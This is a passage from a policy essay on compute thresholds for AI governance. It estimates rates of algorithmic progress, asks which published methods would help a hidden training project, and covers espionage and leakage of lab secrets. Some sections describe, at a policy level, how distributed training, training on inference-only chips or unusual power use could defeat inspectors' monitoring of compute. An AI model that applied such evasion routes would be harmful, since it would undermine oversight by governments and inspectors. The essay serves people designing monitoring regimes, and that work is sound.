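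The lowest of the main estimates comes from experiments rather than from records of past models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without particular innovations to see how much compute each one saved. They then extrapolated the savings to training runs of the size common in 2023. They estimated a 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year, compared with the 22,000-fold gain in the study by Ho and colleagues. The difference could come from better data, innovations they didn't test, or an error in extrapolating across several orders of magnitude.

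Gundlach and colleagues also found that the measured rate of progress depends on which design a model is compared with. If developers keep training one modern type of model with ever more compute, its efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year relative to a design from before the Transformer, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. A high historical rate therefore does not guarantee that today's best methods will soon need much less compute.

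Algorithmic progress may also vary between capabilities. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used earlier models to estimate the highest score that models could normally reach for a given size of pretraining run, then checked whether later models exceeded it. They used about 7,000 model versions and six benchmarks. On four benchmarks this ceiling stayed nearly the same, while in mathematical reasoning it kept rising. The four stable ceilings are hard to reconcile with a tenfold improvement every year, unless older models were already close to the maximum score. A government worried about biological weapons would want to know the rate of progress in the skills needed to develop them, but nobody has published a reliable estimate.

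Some other recent figures are close to the old estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The October 2026 paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a difficult science test has fallen 3.2-fold a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This measures the price of running models rather than training them, so it supports a training rate of about 3 only indirectly.

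For a threshold that governments adopt before the dangerous model exists, it seems sensible to plan for the computing power needed to reach a given capability to fall by a factor of 3 to 10 a year. A capability that first takes 10²⁶ operations to train would then take 10²⁴ two to four years later. The evidence does not exclude slower or much faster progress, and factors above 10 are more plausible for copying an existing model.

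### Whether a cap would slow progress

The formula treats *r* as fixed, but researchers need compute to find and test new methods, so a cap might reduce *r*. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. They point out that an innovation may look unremarkable in small experiments and show its value only in larger ones.

Before *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Capping each developer at eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would capping total operations at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The inventors of the Transformer trained all their models on a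 single machine with eight chips far slower than the H100. Nine of the innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

These caps are far stricter than a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would let developers run thousands of smaller experiments. But the study counts innovations without weighing how much each one saved, and it omits failed experiments, later tests at full scale, and work inside closed laboratories. The compute that inventors use has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett calculates that by 2028 a typical innovation might need about 1,000 H100s, so a cap near that level could slow progress.

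Barnett thinks that by making large runs illegal, a cap might also turn researchers towards methods that take few resources to develop and are most useful for small models. These methods would help a covert programme most. So even if the cap slowed algorithmic progress overall, it might not slow progress on the methods that erode the cap.

### Better methods also help the largest projects

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more people can reach it. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but $5 by 2021, because hardware became cheaper and algorithms improved. The performance effect is that a given investment buys a better model,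 which benefits the biggest spenders too.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effect of algorithmic progress with three developers: a leading company, a medium-sized one, and an individual. At first none of them can build a model with some capability X. As methods improve, the leading company reaches X first, then the medium-sized company, and eventually the individual. By then the leading company has moved on to something more powerful. They conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the largest developers' models and spread later. Their account is conceptual, so it doesn't estimate how long the delays are.

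Under a cap, the performance effect can allow laboratories to develop dangerous capabilities without breaking the rules. If *r* is 3, the largest legal run two years from now will achieve what would take nine times the cap today. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and a dangerous capability currently needs 10²⁸. A laboratory could build it legally after 4.2 years at *r* = 3, or after two years at *r* = 10. The arithmetic is the same as for a hidden project, because the ratio is 100 in both cases.

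The performance effect also means that declared laboratories stay ahead of hidden ones. The largest legal run in this example is 500 times as large as a year-long run on sixteen H100s. The right-hand column of the table therefore also gives the lag between the first legal run with a given capability and the time when the small cluster could start an equally capable one. The world would have almost six years of warning at *r* = 3, but little more than two at *r* = 16.

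Pilz and colleagues want governments to use that period to require large developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and share what they find. They also suggest using the leaders' models for defence, for example to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This works less well where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be in biotechnology. Defence also gets harder if performance has a ceiling, because smaller developers then catch up with the leader's models, and the leader's remaining advantage is having enough chips to run more copies, or faster ones.

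A cap on compute limits the leaders' advantage as well as the danger. The leaders now pull further ahead each year because they keep buying more chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows roughly 10-fold a year, by multiplying yearly gains of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from higher spending and 3-fold from better algorithms. Under a fixed cap on training, only the gain from algorithms would raise what the largest legal run can do. A covert programme that reads the same papers would get that gain too, and if it also added chips, it would catch up with the largest legal run.

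### The cost of lowering the threshold

Governments could respond by lowering the threshold as methods improve. To keep a capability out of reach, they would have to divide the threshold by *r* every year. After three years, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ at *r* = 3, or to 10²³ at *r* = 10, which is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

If the threshold falls exactly as fast as methods improve, an honest laboratory with the best methods can still train a model as good as last year's, but not a better one. A university or small company that doesn't know the latest methods ends up with worse models, because its permitted compute shrinks and its efficiency doesn't rise to compensate. Publishing methods helps these developers keep up, although it is also part of the reason the threshold has to fall.

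Enforcement becomes harder as the limit falls. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would keep about 8,000 H100s busy for a year, while a run of 10²⁴ would need about 80 and a run of 10²³ only eight, which fit in one server. Inspectors could no longer concentrate on large data centres and would have to find and monitor clusters in universities and ordinary businesses. Barnett makes this point about distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over several separate clusters. He notes that lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

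Negotiators could agree on a schedule of reductions in advance to avoid reopening the treaty every year, but they would have to guess *r*. If they lowered the threshold 3-fold each year while methods improved 10-fold, it would be 37 times too high after three years. If they lowered it 10-fold each year while methods improved 3-fold, it would be 37 times too low and would forbid much harmless work. They could instead adjust the threshold to measured progress. Zhang and colleagues propose their method partly as a way to detect changes in the capability available for a given amount of compute. Regulators could use it only if developers disclosed how much compute they had used and allowed others to test the results.

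### Why the erosion is so hard to reverse

*The Closing Window* is about whether governments that do nothing now could still restrain AI development later. Barnett lists fifteen ways they might lose that ability, in four groups: they lose track of chips, thresholds stop working, someone builds or releases a catastrophically dangerous model, or politics makes restraint impossible. His definition of a dangerous model includes systems that could substantially help develop a catastrophic one, such as one that can automate AI research.

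He classes each of the fifteen as reversible, difficult to reverse, or almost impossible to reverse. He considers it reversible if someone defeats the monitoring equipment on chips, and difficult to reverse if existing chips are lost track of. He classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, along with new and much more efficient approaches to AI and the creation or release of dangerous models.

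Barnett does not give a specific reason for this rating, but it is probably that governments can recover chips and repair monitoring equipment but can't make people forget a method. In his table, he rates the failure of restrictions on research as only difficult to reverse. That fits this explanation, because a government can tighten a leaky restriction even though the methods that have already leaked stay known.

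The explanation is strongest for published work. A government might still contain a method that only a few people in one company know, though it could not stop others from discovering it independently. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, made without a scoring method. His institute openly favours an international halt to advanced AI development.

Algorithmic progress also makes other problems on the list worse. Distributed training becomes more dangerous, because a training run that needs less computing power can be spread over fewer clusters. Untracked chips become more useful. And if AI systems learn to do AI research, Barnett expects them to speed up algorithmic progress even without new training runs, which would shorten every time in the table.

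At some point compute governance would probably stop working altogether. Barnett gives the example of a world in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. One H100, which is faster than a consumer chip, performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. For one H100 to produce in a year a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, the compute required would have to fall by a factor of about 8,000. That would take about eight years if the requirement fell threefold each year (*r* = 3) and about four if it fell tenfold (*r* = 10).

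Barnett doubts that anyone will recognise the point of no return in time, because researchers can't say in advance how much compute a dangerous capability will need. He therefore recommends that governments act early by tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, following what AI systems can do, and beginning talks between the United States and China. He thinks these steps would keep the option of restraint open with little sacrifice.

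None of the five would slow algorithmic progress. Barnett leaves limits on research to the later agreement, so methods would keep improving while governments decided whether they wanted one. If they took five years to decide and *r* = 3, they would need a threshold 243 times lower to keep the same capability out of reach.

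## Which findings a small hidden project could use

Yearly rates of algorithmic progress combine very different kinds of findings. A competent engineer can apply some of them within days from a page of equations. Others are of little use without thousands of chips, a large data budget or colleagues who have trained such models before. A covert programme would therefore gain less from published research than a leading laboratory does, but how much less depends on the kind of finding.

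### What fits in a paper

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sorts improvements in language models into five groups: changes to the core learning algorithm, techniques for handling long inputs, optimisations for particular hardware, better data, and post-training methods whose value is hard to express as a saving in compute. Its author wrote the essay quickly and says they are not an expert, but the grouping is useful because some kinds of improvement spread more easily than others.

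Changes to the core algorithm, such as a new architecture or optimiser, spread most easily. An architecture is the arrangement of mathematical operations inside a model, and an optimiser is the rule that adjusts the model's weights during training. Researchers can describe either one in a few pages, and a reader can use it on almost any AI chip.

Anyone can copy a large dataset once its owner releases it. Dwarkesh Podcast's team trained small models, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, on combinations of model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Every dataset in the experiment was public, so a covert programme could get the larger gain by downloading the data. It wouldn't need the matching recipes, because the two kinds of improvement worked largely independently. It may not be able to get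 data that a company buys from human experts or generates with its own models, because a paper can describe such data without supplying it.

Training environments are programs in which a model practises a task, such as repairing software, and receives an automatic score. The idea takes a paragraph to explain, but someone still has to build the environments. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments.

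Only people with similar hardware can reuse hardware-specific engineering. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute one step in a Transformer, made some training runs three times as fast and sped up others by less. A covert programme with the usual Nvidia chips could run the published code, but one with a mixture of smuggled and home-made chips would have to redo much of the work. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to keep repeating such work anyway, as chips and clusters change.

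Practical know-how is the hardest thing to get from a paper. Dwarkesh Podcast's team followed published recipes when they rebuilt GPT-3's design, but still ran into unstable training. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to train a Transformer at larger scale with an older optimiser and a batch size (the number of examples processed together) above 128. Know-how is easier to pass on when developers write it down. For example, the podcast's team used the settings for small models that the developers of OLMo-2, an open model, had published.

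A complete package of code, settings and data saves a newcomer much of this trouble. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published nanochat, a program that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training takes three hours on one server with eight H100s and costs about $73, whereas OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 on GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides this 600-fold fall in cost into 8-fold from better data, 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from optimisations. GPT-2 is harmless by today's standards, but a similar package for a much stronger model would help a covert programme more than any single paper.

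### What the inventors needed

A covert programme could also do its own research, and inspectors would like to know whether they could detect it. The best evidence is Barnett's study of 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He identified the pretraining techniques described in the documentation for those two models and for three earlier ones they were based on, then traced each technique to the paper that introduced it. For each paper, he added up the operations needed to train all the models, including those trained only for comparison, and recorded the total speed of the researchers' chips.

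Eighteen of the 36 innovations took less than 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in under four days. Barnett could find hardware details for only 23 of the innovations, and 13 of those used no more computing power than eight H100s provide.

Inspectors who watch for large training runs would not notice research on this scale, and most proposals exempt clusters as small as eight H100s. They also could not concentrate on a few companies, because Barnett attributes seven of the innovations to academic groups and the inventors were spread over at least seven countries. They would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work to find such research, and even those might not reveal a small team that had never declared itself.

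Methods for coordinating many chips are an exception. Work on one such method, published in 2021, used a cluster as fast as nearly 500 H100s, though the experiments took a negligible number of operations. An inspector who measured only the length of training runs would miss this work, but one who knew where the large clusters were might not. These methods are also of little use to anyone without a large cluster.

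Barnett's study has limits beyond counting every innovation equally and leaving out failed experiments and closed laboratories. He counts only the compute used for each paper, not for the earlier research it built on. Companies may prefer not to reveal their hardware, so the 23 known cases may not be typical. Developers also tend to cite their own colleagues, which affects what gets into the catalogue.

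### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much computation individual innovations save, and whether the saving depends on the size of the run. They describe the saving as a function *f*(*C*). If the old method needs *C* operations to reach some level of performance, the new one needs *C*/*f*(*C*). An innovation is scale-dependent if *f* changes with the size of the run, and scale-independent if it doesn't.

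Researchers began with a small Transformer and swapped its modern components for older ones, one at a time, to see how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared the full modern design with an LSTM, the type of language model common before the Transformer. Based on the product of the separate savings, they would have expected the modern design to be 21.7 times as efficient, but they measured 7.9 times. A project that combines published improvements should therefore not expect its total gain to equal the product of the gains reported in each paper.

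Next they trained LSTMs, modern Transformers and Transformers with 2017-style components at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million weights. The two kinds of Transformer improved at almost the same rate as they grew, so the newer components save roughly the same proportion of compute at any size. The LSTM fell further behind as it grew, needing 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach one level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, they estimated that even an early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

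The other scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Researchers at OpenAI proposed one rule in 2020, and DeepMind's "Chinchilla" paper corrected it in 2022. The two rules give similar results for small runs but diverge as runs grow, and at the 2023 scale the correction cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88 per cent of the total gain from better algorithms, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. In runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the innovations together might cut the computing needed by a factor of 20, which is less than chips improved over a similar period. The researchers conclude that large developers have gained far more from better algorithms than small ones have.

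This offers only limited reassurance about covert programmes, because even a small one could perform far more than 10¹⁶ FLOP, which takes one H100 about 25 seconds. Sixteen H100s, the small cluster considered earlier, would perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, some fifteen times the 2023 scale at which the estimated gains are largest. A hidden project of that size would be small by the standards of a treaty but would still get most of the benefit of the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule.

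A small hidden project could not benefit from future methods that help only in larger runs, and it would gain less from methods that help more in larger runs. Suppose a new method doubles the effective compute of a 10²⁴ FLOP run and multiplies that of a 10²⁶ FLOP run by ten. A declared laboratory working at the larger size had 100 times the effective compute of a hidden project working at the smaller one, and after publication it has 500 times as much. The hidden project can still do more than before, so the paper weakens the compute threshold, but by much less than the laboratory's tenfold gain would suggest.

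*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues from this kind of evidence that a fixed cap on training runs would remain more effective than the usual estimates of algorithmic progress imply. Forethought also thinks Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the effect. They treated mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text, as a constant 2-fold saving. Two other studies estimated the saving at 7-fold for runs of 10²² FLOP and 20-fold for runs of 10²⁰. These estimates disagree, but in both studies the saving increases with scale.

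Some findings help small training runs more than large ones. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering out poor training data helps small runs but harms very large ones. The Dwarkesh Podcast team likewise suspects that larger models have enough spare capacity to cope with bad data. If that is right, published filtering methods would help a small project more than they help the laboratory that developed them.

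The evidence for the central result is limited. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the main estimates extrapolate by about five orders of magnitude, and the pattern might change over that range. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs might have done better with more tuning. They did no experiments on data, and they left out post-training. Forethought expects scale to matter in post-training but finds no conclusive evidence.

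Even so, the result helps with the problem that Barnett counts every innovation equally. The Transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the estimated gain on the logarithmic scale, and it was among the innovations in his catalogue that needed the least compute. Developing it took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in little more than a day. The Chinchilla rule took about 10²³ FLOP, or more than a year's work for eight H100s. Inspectors can't assume that the next important discovery will need a large cluster.

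Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, is more optimistic. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago reviewed the literature and tested several techniques on a model with 165 million weights. Three techniques that help at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. But he argues that the largest advances, including the Transformer, needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

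But a method that helps most in large runs can still take little computing power to invent, as Barnett's figure for the Transformer suggests. The Transformer's advantage was visible in quite small experiments. Josephson's example of multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that reduces a model's memory use, better shows how small experiments can miss a method's value. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, and its value became clear only later.

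### DeepSeek as a partial test

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known developer to have built a leading model while short of chips. American export controls limited its access to the most advanced ones. Josephson reports that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.79 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, while Meta's run for the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours on the more powerful H100. DeepSeek's total is equivalent to about 1,200 chips running for 100 days, excluding the experiments that came before the final run.

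DeepSeek relied heavily on other people's published research. Barnett lists 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, of which the company developed five. The others include the Transformer from Google, an optimiser from a German academic group and several methods for training with less precise arithmetic, which is faster.

By Barnett's estimates, four of DeepSeek's own five innovations took around 10²³ FLOP each to develop, roughly what eight H100s could do in a year. A covert programme with one server would have needed years to run the experiments itself, but DeepSeek published the results, so the programme can read them instead. Josephson adds that DeepSeek's most effective methods work best at large scale, so a project with a handful of chips would save less than DeepSeek did.

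Barnett thinks export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which already have enough hardware for the experiments. Josephson expects the controls to hinder the discovery of major methods without stopping progress altogether. DeepSeek's record fits either view, since nobody knows what it would have discovered with more chips.

DeepSeek, however, operated openly. It could recruit publicly, release models, learn from the people who used them, and attract researchers by letting them publish. A covert programme would have to do without these advantages while hiding its chips, electricity use and staff. Even under export controls, DeepSeek had well over a thousand advanced chips, and inspectors under a treaty might find that many. Its success shows that a skilled team can use published methods to make up for a shortage of hardware, but not that it could do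 so in secret.

### Findings that weaken the monitoring itself

Most of the methods discussed so far reduce the number of chips a project needs. Other findings would make the chips, or what they are doing, harder for inspectors to notice. Barnett singles out distributed training, which spreads one run over separate sites, because it could seriously undermine limits on large runs. Researchers have published on it for several years, and a public project called INTELLECT-1 has used it.

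Distributed training matters because inspectors plan to look for large clusters. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, whether they are in one building or many. If clusters of up to sixteen chips are exempt, a programme would need about 1,800 of them, and staffing and supplying that many sites in secret seems close to impossible. But if better algorithms cut the compute required 10-fold, the programme would need only about 180 clusters.

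Other monitoring measures have similar weak points. The proposal to make inference-only chips depends on those chips being impractical for training, so a good method of training on them would defeat it. Sensors that record power use help only if training uses power differently from permitted work.

Much of this research has legitimate purposes. Distributed training would let universities pool their hardware, and inspectors need to know where their own methods fail. But methods of avoiding detection are most useful to projects that are trying to hide, whereas efficiency gains give declared laboratories better models. Nobody has yet measured how much compute it takes to develop distributed training methods. Barnett recommends measuring this, which would also help show whether inspectors could detect the research.

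### Judging a particular paper

The answers to four questions largely determine how useful a paper is to a covert programme. Two examples at opposite extremes illustrate these questions most clearly.

The high-risk example comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario in which AI companies must do their research in full public view. Researchers come close to continual learning, which would let a model keep learning on the job from fairly small amounts of data. News of the breakthrough spreads around the world, and the scenario calls it "a huge gift" to any covert projects. The low-risk example is an imaginary paper on how to keep 100,000 of the newest chips working efficiently in one data centre.

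| Question | Continual learning | Running 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Would the programme have found it anyway? | Probably not soon, if larger teams have failed to | No, but it has no reason to look |
| Does the paper contain what a reader needs? | Mostly, if the advance is a new architecture or training rule | No, much depends on the particular chips and network |
| Does it help at the programme's size? | Probably, since it needs less data | No, a cluster that large would be very hard to hide |
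| Does it make the programme harder to detect? | Possibly, because learning continues after the training run | No, it encourages developers to put their chips in one place |

A compute threshold is based on the number of operations in a training run, and it isn't clear how to count continual learning, which happens while people are using the model. In *AI 2040*, the breakthrough in continual learning also undermines safety tests, which are done before release and rely on the model not gaining new abilities afterwards.

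Most papers fall between these two, and the third question is the easiest to get wrong. A reviewer in 2019 would have had little reason to worry about multi-query attention, because it offered almost nothing to the small models of the time, but a covert programme with a few hundred chips would want it today.

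## How well unpublished methods stay secret

Withholding a paper delays a covert programme only until it can get the finding another way. The length of the delay depends on how fast the method gets out through spies, departing staff and talkative colleagues, and on how soon somebody else discovers it. There is only indirect evidence for this delay.

### How methods get out

Espionage is the most obvious way for unpublished methods to leak. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets* reports that in March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said American AI companies were almost certainly targets, and that some of their secrets were a few lines of code worth $100 million. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* reports that he assumed some spies had already succeeded. His claims call for some caution because he was asking the government for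 help at the time.

*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo) describes a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government. Gladstone interviewed officials and data-centre operators, and learned of one attack on a leading company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. A former OpenAI researcher also told the firm about a security weakness that colleagues had reported but OpenAI had left unrepaired for months. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. These accounts are second-hand, and victims may never notice the most successful thefts, so the frequency of theft is unknown.

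Staff who change employer take their knowledge with them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues point out in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that former employees may not realise that something they remember is a trade secret. Current employees also reveal information at conferences, at dinners and in online forums. Outsiders can deliberately draw it out of them through apparently innocent conversation, which intelligence officers call elicitation. This suits AI research well, because researchers like to discuss their work and don't always know which details are sensitive.

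A released product can also reveal a method, or at least show that one exists. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, showed that a model could do much better if it reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish how it had trained the model, but only about four months later DeepSeek released R1 and published a workable training method. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model. Nobody outside the two companies can say how closely the methods match.

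DeepSeek may have worked out the method itself. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that until recently only three to five companies, all American, could produce frontier models, and that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match their engineering innovations. As more companies reach that level, others are more likely to rediscover any given method, and one of them is more likely to publish it. If five laboratories know a method and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of publishing it within a year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent.

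A simple model shows how the routes combine. If they are independent, and a method gets out by theft, through staff and by rediscovery at constant monthly rates *a*, *b* and *c*, the average delay in months is

1 / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a method would stay secret for 24 months on average if theft were the only risk, 24 if staff leaks were, and 12 if rediscovery were. With all three risks present, the average is 1/(1/24 + 1/24 + 1/12), or 6 months. Stopping all theft would raise it to 8 months, and stopping staff leaks as well would raise it to 12. Security cannot raise it further, because no laboratory can prevent outsiders from having the same idea.

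### Why an insight is harder to guard than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The term includes methods for training a model, improving it afterwards and running it efficiently, but excludes model weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

Model weights are one very large file, and a company can keep every copy on a few guarded servers. RAND's earlier framework for protecting weights bans them from laptops at the second of its five security levels. A company can't confine a training method this way, because the method may exist at once as code, a design document, a chat message, a whiteboard diagram and several people's memories, any one of which is enough for a thief.

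Four properties affect how easily an insight leaks: how complex it is, how many people need it for their work, where they record it, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished system. Two more affect how much a thief would want it: how many kinds of model it improves and how long it will stay useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Workshop participants told them that an idea as important as the Transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call.

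A method is much more likely to leak when more people know it. If 200 employees know it and each has a 1 per cent chance of giving it away in a year, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. With 20 employees it is 18 per cent. This assumes that people leak independently of each other, but it explains why RAND's recommendations centre on compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge they need.

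A stolen method can also be more useful than stolen weights to a group able to apply it, because the group can use it in every model it trains.

### What protection would take

At a workshop for the RAND study in May 2025, twenty specialists in AI and security rated how feasible each kind of attack would be for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state operation with 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. The researchers list 44 kinds of attack. They took 38 from the earlier study of weights and added six, most of which exploit people's ability to overhear, read and remember an insight. The specialists worried most about human sources. They thought even an amateur could exploit former employees and badly configured systems.

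Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then describe five levels of protection, each of which includes the measures below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical added measures | Cost to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection and private test systems | Very small |
| 2 | Lone professional hackers | Encrypted disks, security training, exit procedures, sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it | Small |
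| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal staff | Formal compartments, labelled documents, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for research | Noticeable limits on how people work |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, travel rules, reporting of relationships, review of publications | A different way of running the organisation |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Government-style vetting, no remote work, nobody in more than one top compartment, living quarters on site | Years of preparation, probably with government help |

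Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many leading developers may already have most of the measures at levels 1 and 2. But the main concern under a treaty is a state's intelligence service, and stopping one takes level 4 or 5. Even for level 5, they say only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations by such a service.

The highest levels of protection also interfere with research. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and strict compartments prevent this. The specialists largely agreed that strong protection was expensive and necessary against states, but they disagreed about whether it was worthwhile. Specialists from traditional cybersecurity were more sceptical of shielded rooms and soundproofing than those from intelligence agencies.

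The ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements of leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate how long a method would stay secret at any level, or recommend which insights a laboratory should protect.

### The lag between closed and open models

The lag between open-weight and closed models is a rough measure of how fast capabilities spread. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models. For each day, Epoch AI took the leading open-weight model and found the most recent date on which no available model was significantly better. This test favours open models, because it counts one as level if it scores higher in as few as 5 per cent of statistical resamples. The lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher estimated score.

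Other comparisons give similar or longer lags. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that one Chinese open model matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months in October 2026. The first open model to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, took more than a year.

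The true gap is probably larger than four months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them for the public tests. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed laboratories also withhold some of their best models.

All these figures measure when models reach similar scores, which may be well before or well after the ideas spread. An open developer might know a closed model's method on the day the model comes out but need months to get enough chips. Or it might catch up by training on the closed model's answers without ever learning the method.

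Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate compute from know-how. They fitted this equation to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025:

ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* log *C* + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*

Here *y* is a model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, *C* is its training compute, *δ* is the progress that all developers shared in a given period, *ν* is the developer's own advantage, and *ε* is whatever remains. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Much of the lag of open-weight models could therefore be due to a shortage of chips rather than of ideas.

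Know-how mattered more for smaller models, which a covert programme would be more likely to train. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. But these figures include the benefits of good data and strong teacher models as well as secret methods. Efficiency also varied 41-fold between the better and worse models of the same developer, so even a company with a good recipe does not get the same benefit from it every time.

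Two models in Epoch AI's data suggest that useful know-how spreads quickly. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's index against GPT-5's 150, with an estimated one-eleventh of the training compute. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 as speculative. Moonshot's engineers clearly did not wait for OpenAI to publish its methods, though they may have learned from other companies' models.

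A covert programme might take longer than open-weight developers to turn the same ideas into a model, because it has to hide. But a state behind such a programme could use its intelligence service to obtain unpublished methods.

### Espionage against the Manhattan Project

Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, despite its wartime military secrecy. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay based on historical studies and archival records, estimates that they made up less than 0.1 per cent of the project's employees. They passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them independently supplied the plutonium bomb's design, which reassured Soviet scientists that the design was not American disinformation.

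The theft also weakened a control on materials. The United States and its allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, and making a uranium bomb from the poorer ore that remained would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet Union. But the poorer ore was good enough to produce plutonium, and the stolen design showed how to make a bomb from plutonium. A better training method could weaken a limit on chips in much the same way.

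The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. The historian David Holloway estimated that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which would mean that spying saved two to three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received. He accepts, however, that the stolen information spared them much uncertainty. The essay leans towards Holloway's estimate because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but treats it as an informed guess.

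If Holloway is right, perfect secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb by another two or three years but not prevented it, because Soviet physicists were good enough to succeed alone. The imperfect secrecy probably gained some time compared with publishing everything, since Soviet scientists had to verify the stolen papers and fill in what was missing, but it is harder to say how much.

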